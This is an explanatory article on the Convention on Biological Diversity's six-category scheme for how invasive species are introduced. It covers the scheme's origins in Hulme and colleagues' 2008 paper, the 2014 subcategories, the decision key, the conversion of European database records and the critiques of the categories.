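# Pathway classification for biological invasions: release, escape, contaminant, stowaway, corridor and unaided

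## What is an introduction pathway, and why sort invasions by route?

A biological invasion is the spread of a species through a region that it reached only because people, directly or indirectly, moved it there. Ships, aircraft, canals and the trade in live plants and animals take organisms past oceans and mountain ranges that used to keep them apart. Few of these species spread, but some of the ones that spread harm native species by eating, infecting or crowding them out. An introduction pathway is the process by which a species gets from one region to another, such as the discharge of ballast water in a port or the sale of garden plants. Since 2014 the Convention on Biological Diversity (CBD), the global treaty on the conservation of nature, has sorted these pathways into six categories: release, escape, contaminant, stowaway, corridor and unaided.

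### Alien, introduced, invasive

The parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity defined the basic terms in 2002, in a footnote to *Alien species that threaten ecosystems, habitats or species*, a decision with fifteen non-binding guiding principles attached. An alien species is a species, subspecies or lower taxon introduced outside its natural past or present distribution, including seeds, eggs and any other part that might survive and reproduce. Introduction is the movement of such a species outside its natural range "by human agency, indirect or direct", either within a country or between countries.

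The word "indirect" extends the definition to species that nobody carried. For example, when a fish swims through a canal into another sea, people contributed to its arrival only by digging the canal. Some ecologists would class such a fish as native. Hulme, Bacher and colleagues (2017), in *Blurring alien introduction pathways risks losing the focus on invasive species policy*, rejected a proposal to do this, arguing that it was unworkable and unwise.

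"Invasive" has no single meaning. Under the treaty's 2002 definition, an alien species is invasive if its introduction or spread threatens biological diversity. Many ecologists use the word for any alien species that spreads widely, harmful or not. The Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES), which reviews research for governments, defines an invasive alien species in its *Glossary* as one that has established itself, has dispersed and has a negative impact. A single fox that got onto Garden Island in Western Australia had an impact there without founding a population, so it would arguably count as invasive under the treaty's definition but not under the other two.

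A vector is the physical carrier, such as a ship or a container. Essl, Bacher and colleagues, in *Crossing Frontiers in Tackling Pathways of Biological Invasions* (2015), include both the vector and its route in the pathway, and IPBES adds the human activity behind the movement. One pathway may therefore involve several vectors. For example, a beetle larva inside a nursery tree may cross the sea in a container and reach a garden in a van. The container and the van are both vectors in one pathway, the trade in live plants.

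### The stages of an invasion

Zoologists used to describe invasions as a series of stages, and botanists as a series of barriers. *A proposed unified framework for biological invasions* (Blackburn, Pyšek and colleagues, 2011) combined the two into four stages, each with its own barriers.

Transport takes individuals over a geographical barrier. Introduction then puts them into the new environment. At this stage, many species meet a barrier that people have built, such as a cage, fence or quarantine laboratory. In the third stage, establishment, the individuals have to survive and reproduce until the population sustains itself, which usually takes several generations. In the last stage, spread, the population disperses into conditions less and less like those at the point of arrival, so in effect it has to establish itself repeatedly.

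A pathway acts in the first two stages, carrying organisms over the geographical barrier and into the wild. The routes differ most at the barrier of captivity or cultivation. A caged parrot or a garden shrub that has been brought across an ocean still has to escape, whereas larvae in ballast water and earthworms in soil never meet this barrier, because people unknowingly put them straight into the environment. Once a population lives in the wild, the original pathway plays no further part unless it keeps bringing in new individuals, but other routes (secondary pathways) may then spread the species within the region.

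Entering a pathway does not guarantee that a species will establish. In Australia's search for insects to control the invasive shrub *Mimosa pigra*, researchers formally assessed at least 45 species, tested 32 of them in Australian quarantine and released 14. One insect, *Temnocerus debilis*, never left quarantine because an application to release it failed. Another, *Sibinia fastigiata*, was released repeatedly but never established, perhaps because the shrub flowers at different times in Australia and in its native range. The same species can also reach different stages of invasion in different places. Budgerigars that escape from cages in Britain soon die. A free-flying flock on Tresco, in the Isles of Scilly, bred from 1972 to 1975, apparently only because people fed and sheltered it. In Florida, the bird spread quite widely before its numbers fell for unknown reasons.

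Different measures suit different stages of an invasion. The guiding principles of the Convention on Biological Diversity put prevention first, then eradication, then containment and long-term control, because prevention is generally far cheaper than anything a state can do after a species has become established. This is the main reason pathways matter to policy.

How a species arrives may matter much less to ecology than to management. Hoffmann and Courchamp (2016) argue that species that arrive naturally face the same barriers of survival, reproduction and dispersal as species that people bring, so colonisation works the same way in both cases. This is plausible for the later stages, but it does not weaken the case for managing pathways, because prevention happens earlier and Hoffmann and Courchamp accept that human transport brings more species and more individuals.

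### Propagule pressure

A propagule is any living material, from a spore to an adult animal, that is or can become a mature organism. Propagule pressure combines the number of individuals that arrive with the number of separate arrivals, and a simple calculation shows why it matters. Suppose that every arrival has the same chance *p* of founding a lasting population, and that each succeeds or fails independently of the others. One arrival fails with probability 1 − *p*. All *n* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance that at least one establishes is therefore

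1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With *p* = 0.01, the chance of an invasion is about 10% for 10 arrivals, 63% for 100 and 95% for 300. These figures are an illustration, not an estimate for any real species. The National Academies' *Relationship between Propagule Pressure and Establishment Risk* (2011), part of a study of how clean ships' ballast water should be, derives the same curve for individual organisms. The curve's shape matters to regulators because a control that cuts arrivals by two thirds, from 300 to 100, still leaves a 63% chance of an invasion. A further cut to 10 arrivals lowers the chance much more, to about 10%.

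The independence assumption leaves out Allee effects, in which a population grows more slowly, or shrinks, when it is sparse. For example, animals that arrive singly often cannot find mates. To allow for this, the National Academies rewrite the formula as 1 − e^(−α*n*^*c*), where α = −ln(1 − *p*). With *c* = 1 this is the original curve, and with *c* above 1 the curve becomes S-shaped, so that small releases do worse than independence would suggest. An analyst has to fit α and *c* to the data together. Organisms also drift apart after release, so even a large arrival can become sparse. But several small releases close together in space and time behave much like one big one.

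Organisms that arrive together also share the same risks. A hundred beetles in one consignment all face the same frost, while ten consignments of ten, spread over ten years, do not. According to the review *Role of Propagule Pressure in Biological Invasions*, larger groups mainly protect a small population against chance births and deaths, while more separate arrivals mainly protect it against changes in the environment. The value of *p* also varies with the species, the site, and the condition and source of the organisms. Starlings failed to establish in New York before a later introduction succeeded.

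The evidence that the number of individuals released matters is nonetheless strong. In *Dissecting the null model for biological invasions*, Cassey, Delean and colleagues (2018) pooled 56 studies of plants and animals and found that, overall, releasing more individuals had a clear positive effect on establishment. In the 11 experimental studies with usable raw data, the odds of establishing (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) rose about elevenfold for every tenfold increase in the number released. Most of the change occurred between 10 and 100 individuals. They conclude that managers would have to keep releases below 10 individuals to be fairly confident of preventing establishment, and that some risk would remain even then.

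The pattern may break down for releases of ten or fewer birds. *Propagule pressure does not consistently predict the outcomes of exotic bird introductions* (2019) examines 227 historical releases of between two and ten birds, and a regression across them shows no link between the number released and success. Pairs established in 27% of cases. From that rate, the simple formula predicts about 79% for groups of ten, but the actual figure was 24%, though from only 17 releases. People released different species in different places, and those differences may well have hidden the effect of a few extra birds. The formula is most useful for showing how, on busy routes, many introductions that each have a small chance of success can add up to a large chance that at least one succeeds.

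### Two reasons to sort by route

A regulator could instead ban a list of species. One argument for looking at routes as well is that a single route carries many species at once. Ballast water, shipping containers and commercial imports each repeatedly release tens to hundreds of species, of which only a small subset establishes. The arithmetic above also applies to species. If a ship discharges 100 species, each with an independent 1% chance of establishing, the chance that at least one does is again 63%. Nobody can list all these species in advance, and the National Academies point out that surveyors who sample ballast tanks often cannot identify the organisms to species. A rule that makes ships treat their ballast water covers these unidentified organisms, while a ban on named species does not.

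The other reason is that routes involve people and businesses that can be regulated, such as shipowners, nurseries and importers. The guiding principles of the Convention on Biological Diversity depend on identifying them. Whoever proposes an intentional introduction should normally have to show that it is unlikely to threaten biological diversity, and whoever is responsible for introducing an invasive species in breach of national law should pay for its control. For unintentional introductions, the principles list sectors to watch, including fisheries, forestry, horticulture, shipping, tourism and the pet industry.

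Essl and colleagues give a case in which both reasons apply. The European Union banned imports of maple plants from China for several years because the citrus longhorned beetle travelled in them, and exporters had to take measures to keep the beetle out. The rule covered a specific commodity from a specific country, and identifiable firms had to comply with it. The reasons apply less well when a species spreads by itself from a neighbouring country, because nobody is moving anything at that stage.

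### The situation before 2008

Governments need a common list of routes to regulate by route, and they had none before 2008. Databases of alien species listed almost 30 pathways, in terms that varied so much that researchers could not easily compare them. The CBD distinguished only intentional from unintentional introductions.

Two classes were too few, and the line between them was unclear. Under the 2002 definitions, an introduction is intentional if people deliberately move or release the species, and unintentional otherwise. If a dealer imports a parrot and it then escapes through a window, the bird fits both classes. The dealer moved it deliberately, but nobody intended the escape, and the guiding principles list the pet industry among the common pathways of unintentional introduction. The unintentional class also included both larvae in ballast water and weed seeds in a sack of grain,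 although a shipping line and a grain merchant need quite different rules.

For years, many alien-species databases did not consistently record even whether an introduction was intentional. Essl and colleagues surveyed the 196 databases still online in August 2014 and found that only 20% of those covering land species and 36% of those covering marine species did so. Depending on the environment, 79% to 92% gave no definitions of their pathway terms.

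In 2008 the ecologist Philip Hulme and colleagues proposed a number between two and thirty: the six categories that the CBD later adopted.

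## How did the six categories become the international standard?

Hulme and 14 co-authors published the categories in *Grasping at the routes of biological invasions* (2008), in the *Journal of Applied Ecology*. They wanted one scheme that would work for any kind of organism, on land or in water. Vertebrates tended to arrive as deliberate releases, plants as escapes and invertebrates as contaminants, so a list made for one group could easily miss the main routes of another.

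### Three mechanisms, six pathways

The scheme begins with three ways an organism can enter a new region: through an imported commodity, through the arrival of a transport vector, or by spreading on its own from a neighbouring region.

When an imported organism is itself the commodity, the pathway is release if people bring it in to live in the wild, and escape if they mean to keep it in a cage, pond or garden and it gets out. A contaminant is an organism unintentionally brought in with goods that it lives in or on. A stowaway travels with the ship or lorry, whatever the cargo. For organisms that move by themselves, the pathway is corridor if they needed something that people had built, such as a canal, and unaided if they did not.

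Most governments and databases use the wording in *Pathways of introduction of invasive species, their prioritization and management* (2014), a note by the Secretariat of the Convention on Biological Diversity that adopted the 2008 framework. The note defines release as the intentional introduction of live alien organisms for human use in the natural environment, such as the insects that Australian researchers released to control *Mimosa pigra*. "Use" is meant broadly and includes moving a threatened species to a new place to save it.

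Escape is the movement of organisms into the natural environment from confinement, where people had deliberately brought them. An example is mink getting out of a fur farm. The definition also covers "irresponsible release", such as throwing live food into a river or fishing there with live bait. These acts count as escapes even though they are deliberate, because the pathway depends on why people imported the organism.

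A contaminant is an organism that people move unintentionally with a commodity they transfer on purpose, through trade, development assistance or emergency relief. The citrus longhorned beetle, for example, reached Europe inside Chinese maples. A stowaway travels attached to a vessel or vehicle, or in its equipment or ballast, as larvae do in a ship's ballast tanks.

Corridor means spread into a new region made possible only by the construction of transport infrastructure. The standard case is a Red Sea fish that swims through the Suez Canal into the Mediterranean. Unaided means the later natural spread of a species that people had already introduced elsewhere by one of the other five pathways. For example, the descendants of escaped parrots may fly across a border into a country where nobody ever kept the species.

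In the 2008 paper, Hulme and his co-authors described the third mechanism as natural spread from a neighbouring region where the species is itself alien. That description fits the parrots but not the fish, which is native to the Red Sea. The 2014 note describes the mechanism only as "natural spread from a neighbouring region", which fits both.

The contaminant category also changed slightly. It was called "contaminant" in 2008, but the 2014 note calls it "transport-contaminant". The new name pairs it with "transport-stowaway", although the note still groups it with release and escape under the movement of commodities. In practice, this ambiguity makes wood packaging hard to classify, because the crates and pallets that carry insects are not quite goods or vehicles. The note's table lists wood packaging under stowaways, while graphs that the same specialists produced a few months later put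 it among the contaminants.

### From Aichi Target 9 to the 2014 note

In 2010 the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity agreed a set of goals for 2020, the Aichi targets. Target 9 committed them to identifying and prioritising invasive alien species and their pathways, controlling or eradicating the priority species, and having measures in place to manage the pathways.

The treaty's own documents still contained no common list of pathways. An expert group had mentioned hull fouling, civil air transport, military activities, emergency relief, scientific research, tourism, pets and live bait, among others. Later decisions added biofuel crops, hunting and online marketplaces. These items were a mix of means of transport, purposes and a sales channel.

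In decision XI/28 of 2012, *Invasive alien species*, the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity asked the Executive Secretary, who heads the Secretariat, to prepare a preliminary list of the most common pathways, propose ways of prioritising them, and identify tools for managing them.

The Invasive Species Specialist Group of the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) did most of the work on the list, with the UK's Centre for Ecology and Hydrology and CABI, an international organisation that runs a large compendium of invasive species. They compared the classifications already in use, used the six pathways of 2008 as the upper level and added 44 subcategories beneath them. The Secretariat presented the result to the treaty's scientific advisory body in Montreal in June 2014, as document UNEP/CBD/SBSTTA/18/9/Add.1.

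| Category | Subcategories | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Release | 8 | Biological control; hunting; fishery in the wild; erosion control |
| Escape | 12 | Horticulture; pets and aquarium species; fur farms; aquaculture |
| Contaminant | 10 | Nursery material; seed contaminants; parasites on animals; timber trade |
| Stowaway | 11 | Ballast water; hull fouling; containers; people and their luggage |
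| Corridor | 2 | Interconnected waterways, basins and seas; tunnels and land bridges |
| Unaided | 1 | Natural dispersal across borders |

Some of the parties' earlier terms did not become subcategories. Tourism became part of "people and their luggage/equipment". Military activities and emergency relief were dropped because an army may bring in a snail on a tank, a weed in its food supplies or a beetle in a container, and the scheme already covers each of these. The drafters treated online marketplaces as a factor that makes other pathways riskier, not as a pathway. In all these cases they classified by how the organism travels, regardless of who moves it or why. An analyst who wants to know how many species armies have spread therefore needs information that the scheme's categories don't record.

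The two levels serve different users, as the IUCN specialists explained in an update, the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Analysis on pathways for the introduction of invasive alien species* (October 2014). Legislators can work with broad categories that correspond to liability and to what a law can feasibly control. Quarantine officers need enough detail to decide which goods to search. A risk assessor may need to know how much of a particular commodity comes in, how heavily it is infested, and how many individuals it takes to found a population. The specialists accepted that even the 44 subcategories may be too coarse for risk assessment, and recommended nesting more detailed schemes inside them.

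The same update lists only five main categories. The specialists treated unaided spread separately from introduction, because a bird that flies over a border by itself has not obviously moved by human agency. The June note had kept it in the list on the grounds that such spread can happen only because people intervened earlier. Both positions are consistent with the treaty's definition, which does not specify how indirect human agency may be, but the six-category version became the standard.

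### Testing the scheme on existing records

The drafters checked their list by mapping two databases onto it. The Global Invasive Species Database, which the IUCN group runs, then covered about 800 of the world's most important invasive species. DAISIE, a European inventory, covered more than 13,000 alien species, most of them not known to be invasive. According to the Convention on Biological Diversity, 99% of the data in the global database and 81% of those in DAISIE matched a category and subcategory directly. Experts had to go through the remaining entries because the databases' own definitions did not translate directly. They found no pathway missing from the scheme.

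These figures show that a database manager could switch to the new terms without having to start again, a real obstacle in 2014. They are weaker evidence that the categories are sound. The drafters had used both databases to build the scheme, so a good fit was likely. Full coverage was also easy to reach because subcategories such as "other intentional release", "other escape from confinement" and "other means of transport" cover whatever the specific ones leave out. And because the exercise compared one set of labels with another, it could not detect errors in the original records. If DAISIE recorded a plant as a garden escape when it had really arrived in a sack of seed, the wrong label would still have mapped easily to the new scheme.

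The October update applied the scheme to a third source, a British database of nearly 3,000 alien species. This made it possible to compare global, European and national data using the same categories, which had been the main reason for wanting a common list.

### What the parties decided

Scientific papers often state that the Convention on Biological Diversity "adopted" the scheme. This overstates the scheme's legal standing, though it does little harm as shorthand.

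The parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity dealt with the note at their twelfth meeting, in Pyeongchang, South Korea, in October 2014. The result was decision XII/17, also titled *Invasive alien species*. In paragraph 6(d), the parties called on one another, and invited other governments, to consider "making use of" the categorization when writing or carrying out their strategies on invasive species. They were to consider it "on a voluntary basis". The decision does not adopt the categories, and it does not welcome or take note of the document that contains them. Elsewhere in the decision the parties do "welcome" things, such as a new information partnership, so the difference in wording is probably deliberate.

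The scientific advisory body sent governments its proposed text in June, in the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Review of work on invasive alien species and considerations for future work*. That text already included the words "on a voluntary basis", so governments did not weaken a stronger draft in Pyeongchang. The parties also invited the IUCN group to "continue and complete" its pathway analysis, which suggests that they saw the scheme as useful but unfinished.

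A government that sorts its records differently therefore breaches no obligation. The six categories became a standard because people who keep databases and write strategies chose to use them, and the decision gave those people a common text to cite.

Later decisions have strengthened the scheme's position somewhat. In December 2022 the parties replaced the Aichi targets with the Kunming-Montreal Global Biodiversity Framework. Its Target 6 calls for states to identify and manage pathways, prevent the introduction and establishment of priority invasive alien species, and cut the rates of introduction and establishment of other known or potential invasive species by at least 50% by 2030. Aichi Target 9 had set no numerical goal for reducing these rates. Target 6 also covers eradication and control, especially in priority sites such as islands.

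Target 6 makes consistent counting more valuable, though it does not mention the six categories. A state could report a falling total without any pathway data, but it would have to record routes the same way each year to find out whether its ballast-water or plant-import rules had contributed.

The parties returned to the scheme in Cali, Colombia, in the Convention on Biological Diversity's decision 16/18, *Invasive alien species* (2024). They endorsed several sets of voluntary guidance and urged one another to use them, within their capabilities and in line with their priorities. One suggested action is to use the 2014 categorization for a common understanding and nomenclature of pathways. "Endorse" and "urge" are stronger than "consider", but the guidance is still voluntary, and the suggestion is one of nine management actions in an annex on climate change and other causes of biodiversity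 loss.

### From a policy note to a data standard

Even with an agreed list of names, two people could use the names differently. Harrower and colleagues published guidance on interpreting the categories in 2017, and in 2018 the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity asked its Secretariat to help develop and use information on pathways and their impact.

The categories also became part of Darwin Core, a common format in which museums, monitoring schemes and researchers exchange data about organisms. In 2020 TDWG, the standards body that maintains Darwin Core, added a list of permitted values for the field "pathway". The current version, TDWG's *Pathway Controlled Vocabulary List of Terms* (2025), contains the six categories and all 44 subcategories. A record of a mussel that arrived on a ship's hull should contain the value "hullFouling", whatever country it comes from or language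 its author works in, so that a computer can combine it with thousands of other records.

Darwin Core's inclusion of the six categories may matter more to data users than the wording of any decision, because a database that follows Darwin Core uses the categories even if its country's government has never considered them.

TDWG's vocabulary replaced the three top-level mechanisms of 2008 with "intentional", "unintentional", and "corridor and dispersal". This moved contaminants out of the commodity group and put them with stowaways under "unintentional". Release and escape make up "intentional", since in both cases people brought the organism in and meant to keep it alive.

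The 2014 note by the Convention on Biological Diversity did not resolve the old ambiguity over escapes. One paragraph classes them as unintentional, while another applies the treaty's guiding principle on intentional introductions to both release and escape. The drafters explain that intention cuts across the six categories and does not define them. Anyone comparing totals of "intentional" introductions from two sources therefore has to check how each classifies escapes. Escape is the largest category in many datasets, so switching it between intentional and unintentional can reverse the result.

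## How is a species assigned to a pathway, and do experts agree?

An analyst uses an official decision key to assign a species to one of the six categories, answering two or three questions about how it arrived. The category is usually clear if someone documented the arrival, but for many species nobody did. Experts also disagree about the boundaries of some categories. It is unclear how often they disagree, because the European project that applied the scheme to more than 4,000 species settled disputes through review and discussion and did not publish a disagreement rate.

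### The decision key

Harrower, Scalera and colleagues (2017), in *Guidance for interpretation of CBD categories on introduction pathways*, explained the categories with examples. The later edition, the European Commission's *Guidance for interpretation of the CBD categories of pathways for the introduction* (2020), contains a flowchart with five questions:

1. Did people transport the species to the new region, or did it get there under its own power? If people transported it, go to question 3.
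2. Did it use something people had built, such as a canal, tunnel or bridge? If yes, the pathway is corridor. If no, it is unaided.
3. Did people mean to transport it? If no, go to question 5.
4. Did they mean it to live in the wild or in a confined or managed place? The wild makes it a release, and confinement makes it an escape.
5. Is the species ecologically associated with the organisms or goods it came with? If yes, it is a contaminant. If no, it is a stowaway.

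Further flowcharts lead from each category to its subcategories. Users should treat the result as preliminary until they have read the full description of the pathway, because the descriptions contain exceptions that the flowchart leaves out.

"Mean to transport" refers only to the journey. If a traveller unpacks a suitcase, finds a lizard and lets it go in the garden, the lizard is a stowaway, because nobody intended to bring it.

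Whether an introduction counts as a release or an escape depends on why the species was imported, so mink that animal rights activists set free from a fur farm count as escapes. Florida's Burmese pythons probably descend partly from unwanted pets and partly from animals that got out when Hurricane Andrew destroyed a breeding facility in 1992. Both origins count as escapes, so the pythons can be classified even though nobody knows the exact mix.

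Confinement includes fields and gardens because people manage them, even though nothing stops the seeds from blowing away. An agave that spread from a private garden would therefore be an escape. The agaves that people planted in open country on some Mediterranean islands, to please tourists who wanted a "Wild West" landscape, are releases. Some researchers classify ornamental plants differently. In a 2026 preprint, ornamental lantana and knotweed count as releases, although the CBD scheme puts horticulture under escape.

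The question about ecological association can place a single species in two pathways. In an example from the Convention on Biological Diversity, an insect that lays its eggs on a traded plant is a contaminant of that plant, but adults of the same insect that happen to enter a cargo container are stowaways. The key classifies arrivals, so an analyst has to go through it again for every route a species has used. The New Guinea flatworm, for example, probably reached several Pacific islands as a contaminant, in the soil of potted plants, but it counts as a release on Guam because people took it there deliberately to control giant African snails.

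### Difficult cases

The single-celled alga *Alexandrium*, some species of which make shellfish poisonous to eat, can travel in ballast water or with live oysters. Either route is easy to classify with the key. The alga is a stowaway in ballast water and a contaminant when it arrives with oysters for farming, since the contaminant category includes organisms carried on or in an animal and in the water that keeps the animal alive on the journey. It is harder to establish which route the alga took, because finding it in a water sample from a bay with both a port and an oyster farm is consistent with either.

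How the harlequin ladybird was introduced is clearer than how to classify it. Growers brought this Asian beetle to glasshouses, orchards and gardens in Europe and North America to eat aphids. The European Commission classifies the species under release, as biological control, rather than under escape from confinement, because glasshouses are built for the crop and the ladybirds can usually leave.

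Its guidance is inconsistent on this point. One sentence assigns a control agent to escape if the growers had taken measures to keep it in. The next puts all biological control under release, including in greenhouses, with a note that this seems to contradict the definition. Two careful analysts could therefore classify the same species differently. The ladybird later spread into surrounding regions by flying, and also as a contaminant and a stowaway. A country it reached only by flying would record it as unaided, while a record for Europe as a whole would still show a release.

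In 2021, zebra mussels turned up in American pet shops on moss balls, which are balls of green alga sold for aquariums. Nobody meant to import the mussels, so they were either contaminants or stowaways. But zebra mussels can attach to many surfaces and don't need moss balls, so it is hard to say whether the mussels and the moss balls are ecologically associated.

Pergl, Brundu and colleagues (2020), in *Applying the Convention on Biological Diversity Pathway Classification to alien species*, describe a way to settle such cases. A species is a contaminant if the thing carrying it is itself a commodity, and a stowaway if that thing is only a means of transport. Moss balls are a commodity, so the mussels on them are contaminants. They remain contaminants even if a customer empties the aquarium into a lake, whereas a goldfish from the same tank would be an escape.

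Under this test, wood packaging is a stowaway pathway because a pallet only carries other goods, and the CBD's list also classifies it that way. But a beetle larva that feeds inside the wood clearly has an ecological association with it, so by the flowchart's own question the larva is a contaminant. For example, a larva of the emerald ash borer, an East Asian beetle that kills ash trees in North America, is classified as a contaminant under "timber trade" if it is in firewood, but as a stowaway if it is in a pallet. Anyone counting the wood-boring insects that trade has spread therefore has to search both categories.

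### Converting the European records

The European Alien Species Information Network (EASIN), the European Commission's database of alien species, used its own version of the 2008 categories, so its managers had to convert thousands of records to the CBD scheme. Tsiamis, Cardoso and Gervasini (2017) first compared the two systems in *The European Alien Species Information Network on the Convention on Biological Diversity*. Five of the six main categories matched (83%). EASIN had included the sixth, unaided, under "other".

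Like the drafters' own tests of the scheme, this compared lists of labels, so the 83% is not a measure of expert agreement.

The subcategories matched much less well. EASIN had 20 and the CBD 44, and only 10 had an exact equivalent. About 5,500 species, 51% of those with a recorded pathway, had no direct match. For instance, EASIN filed 3,382 species under "trade of contaminated commodities", which could mean any of ten CBD subcategories. According to Tsiamis and colleagues, 80% of vertebrates and 66% of plants matched directly, compared with 28% of invertebrates and 1% of fungi.

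A simple rule converted some of these records. Land animals listed under "game animals" became "hunting", and aquatic ones became "fishery in the wild". For the rest, somebody had to look up each species. Pergl and colleagues did this for 4,169 species, about 30% of the EASIN catalogue.

Each taxonomic group had three or four experts, who each assessed a share of its species. They searched journals, databases and unpublished reports, and gave at least one reference for every pathway they recorded. They distinguished primary pathways, which brought a species into Europe from outside, from secondary ones, which spread it between European countries. Where they found nothing about Europe, they could infer a pathway from evidence from other parts of the world or about closely related species.

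Each assignment also received a confidence rating, based on the quality of the evidence and of its source. Direct evidence that the species had used the pathway in Europe rated high. Indirect evidence, such as individuals growing near a botanic garden, rated intermediate, as did direct evidence from another region. A guess based on similar species rated low. Among sources, peer-reviewed papers and respected reports rated high, credible reports and expert statements intermediate, and anonymous or non-expert publications low. The overall confidence was the lower of the two ratings, so a guess in a peer-reviewed paper still received low confidence.

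A second expert from the same group then checked the pathway and the rating, and could reject either or add pathways. Further experts reviewed the result. One error found during the review was that experts had filed invertebrates under forestry or horticulture when they were contaminants of the trees and garden plants imported through those pathways.

Pergl and colleagues do not report how often the reviewers disagreed with the first expert. That rate would probably have understated disagreement, because each reviewer started from the first expert's answer. A proper test would compare the answers of two experts who classified the same species separately, using the same documents.

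### What the experts found

The project recorded 7,658 combinations of a species and a pathway, supported by 2,288 references. The experts found no usable evidence for 387 species, which left 3,782 with at least one pathway. The table shows the most common primary pathway in each group and its share of the species with at least one pathway.

| Group | Species assessed | Commonest route into Europe | Share |
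|---|---|---|---|
| Land invertebrates | 2,102 | Contaminant on plants | 32.2% |
| Marine and freshwater invertebrates | 718 | Stowaway in ballast water | 53.7% |
| Microorganisms, including fungi | 567 | Contaminant of nursery material | 72.5% |
| Plants | 434 | Escape from ornamental planting | 46.4% |
| Vertebrates | 180 | Release, "other intentional" | 28.3% |
| Algae | 129 | Stowaway on ships' hulls | 53.5% |
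| Nematodes | 39 | Contaminant, as parasites on plants | 46.2% |

The broad pattern is plausible because people usually bring in plants and vertebrates on purpose, while small organisms travel unnoticed with goods and ships. Confidence in the assignments followed the same division. Fungi and pathogens had the highest share of low-confidence assignments, while vertebrates, plants and parasites such as nematodes mostly had intermediate or high confidence. A deliberate import, such as deer for hunting, is more likely to leave a record than an accidental one, such as a fungus in a flowerpot.

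The table is a poor guide to which pathways matter most across Europe. The project covered species whose old EASIN label did not convert directly, so it left out many with simpler records. It included only 434 of the roughly 6,600 plants in the catalogue. It also counted species regardless of how many individuals had arrived by each route.

### Missing evidence

Of the 387 species without a pathway, 327 were fungi and other pathogens, more than half of all the microorganisms in the project. The others were 51 land arthropods, eight aquatic invertebrates and one plant, the musk thistle.

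Missing evidence also affects the species that were assigned a pathway. Experts classified many land arthropods as contaminants because they knew which plants the species lived on and inferred that they had travelled with those plants. Inspectors had intercepted only a few of these species on the supposed route. Some may well have arrived by chance in vehicles or containers, where people increasingly find them, so Pergl and colleagues think their data understate how many species were stowaways.

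Unaided spread is widely expected but rarely documented. Most established insects can presumably cross a European border by themselves. But the project required a reference for every pathway, so it recorded unaided secondary spread for only 54 land invertebrates, compared with 733 that spread as contaminants on plants. Pergl and colleagues describe unaided as the most common secondary pathway for most groups, but in their counts it is clearly first only for microorganisms and vertebrates. The low counts for other groups probably reflect what people document more than how species move.

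Some gaps are hard to fill even in principle. When a species has been found in only a few places, it may be impossible to tell whether it arrived several times from outside Europe or arrived once and spread. Genetic analysis has settled this for some insects and plants. For other species, mainly marine ones, nobody knows whether they are alien. Asking how such a species was introduced makes little sense, because knowing the answer would require knowing that it was alien.

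### Several pathways for one species

A species may have two pathways on record because it used both. In Hulme and colleagues' 2008 data, 62.5% of species had one pathway and 5.6% had three or more, so about 32% had two. Species in the 2020 project averaged two pathways each, but this includes secondary pathways as well as primary ones.

Analysts therefore cannot add up the shares of different pathways as if each species had only one. Among marine and freshwater invertebrates, experts listed ballast water for 381 species and hull fouling for 341. This group had 620 species with any primary pathway, so at least 102 had both.

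The meaning of "both" is less clear for these species. Some probably did travel in ballast tanks and on hulls. But Tsiamis and colleagues had warned that even experts would struggle to tell the ship-related subcategories apart, so a double entry may sometimes mean that the species came by ship and nobody knows whether it was in the ballast tanks or on the hull. This matters to regulators because a rule on ballast water alone will not keep out a species that regularly uses both routes. If the species uses only one, the rule might be sufficient or might achieve nothing, depending on which one.

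### Unclear boundaries

More evidence would not resolve every dispute, because some subcategories overlap. Escape includes both "horticulture", for plants that get out of nurseries or are lost in transit, and "ornamental purpose other than horticulture", for plants that spread from gardens and parks. The sources often show only that a species is a garden plant. In the 2020 project, experts chose "ornamental" for 201 plants and "horticulture" for 47, and a different team could easily have divided them differently. "Contaminant on plants" and "contaminant nursery material" overlap in a similar way, because nurseries sell plants.

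These errors disappear when an analyst uses only the six main categories, because both garden subcategories are escapes and both plant subcategories are contaminants. But uncertainty between contaminant and stowaway, or between release and escape, also affects the totals for the main categories.

Pergl and colleagues concluded that the scheme was robust but needed clearer wording. Most of their proposed changes are small. They would add a short description to each subcategory's name and state that "contaminant on plants" excludes the nursery trade. They would also split "seed contaminant" in two, because a weed seed among seeds for planting is much more likely to grow than one in grain headed for a mill.

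Other amendments deal with routes that fit the scheme badly. After the Japanese tsunami of 2011, living colonies of a bryozoan, a small marine animal, crossed the Pacific to Hawaii and North America. Ocean currents can carry such animals on plastic and other debris, which looks like unaided spread. Pergl and colleagues prefer to class it as stowaway, because the animals could not have used the currents in this way without human litter. Trawlers also catch fish by accident and throw them back alive somewhere else. Other researchers had classed these fish as releases, but Pergl and colleagues recommend treating them as stowaways with fishing equipment.

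Pergl and colleagues' most far-reaching proposal is a new subcategory under release for unwanted aquarium fish and other pets, which the guidance counts as escapes even when their owners dump them. They argue that most aquarium species reach the wild through deliberate dumping, and that calling them escapes hides the need to persuade owners to stop. The change would move species from one main category to another, making new totals hard to compare with old ones. It would also abandon the rule that the purpose of the import decides the category. They accept that without a systematic revision of the whole scheme, the change could cause more confusion than it removes.

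## Are these the right categories?

Pergl and colleagues wanted mostly small changes to the scheme, but other researchers have proposed larger ones. Some would let each country write its own subcategories or would separate a species' arrival in a region from its later spread. One group would stop counting species that swim through canals as alien. Some of these changes would make new records hard to compare with old ones.

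### Five tests

*Classifying the introduction pathways of alien species* (Faulkner, Hulme and colleagues, 2020) proposed five tests for any pathway scheme and applied them separately to the six main categories and the 44 subcategories. The main categories passed all five tests, but the subcategories did not fully pass any. The paper appeared in *Frameworks used in Invasion Science*, a special issue of *NeoBiota* (Wilson, Daehler and colleagues, 2020).

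| Test | Requirement | Result for the 44 | Example of the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compatible | Categories are no finer than the available data | Partly | Records often do not show whether a marine species came in ballast water or on a hull |
| Actionable | Each category matches a specific intervention | Partly | The same plant-health standards cover several kinds of plant contaminant |
| General | Categories apply across species groups, habitats, regions and periods | No | "Horticulture" applies only to plants |
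| Equivalent | No category is a subset of another on the same level | No | "Fur farms" is a subset of "farmed animals" |
| Distinct | Users can easily tell the categories apart | Uncertain | Many plants fit both "horticulture" and "ornamental" |

The last result is uncertain because the official guidance now defines each subcategory in detail, but few people had tested those definitions by 2020.

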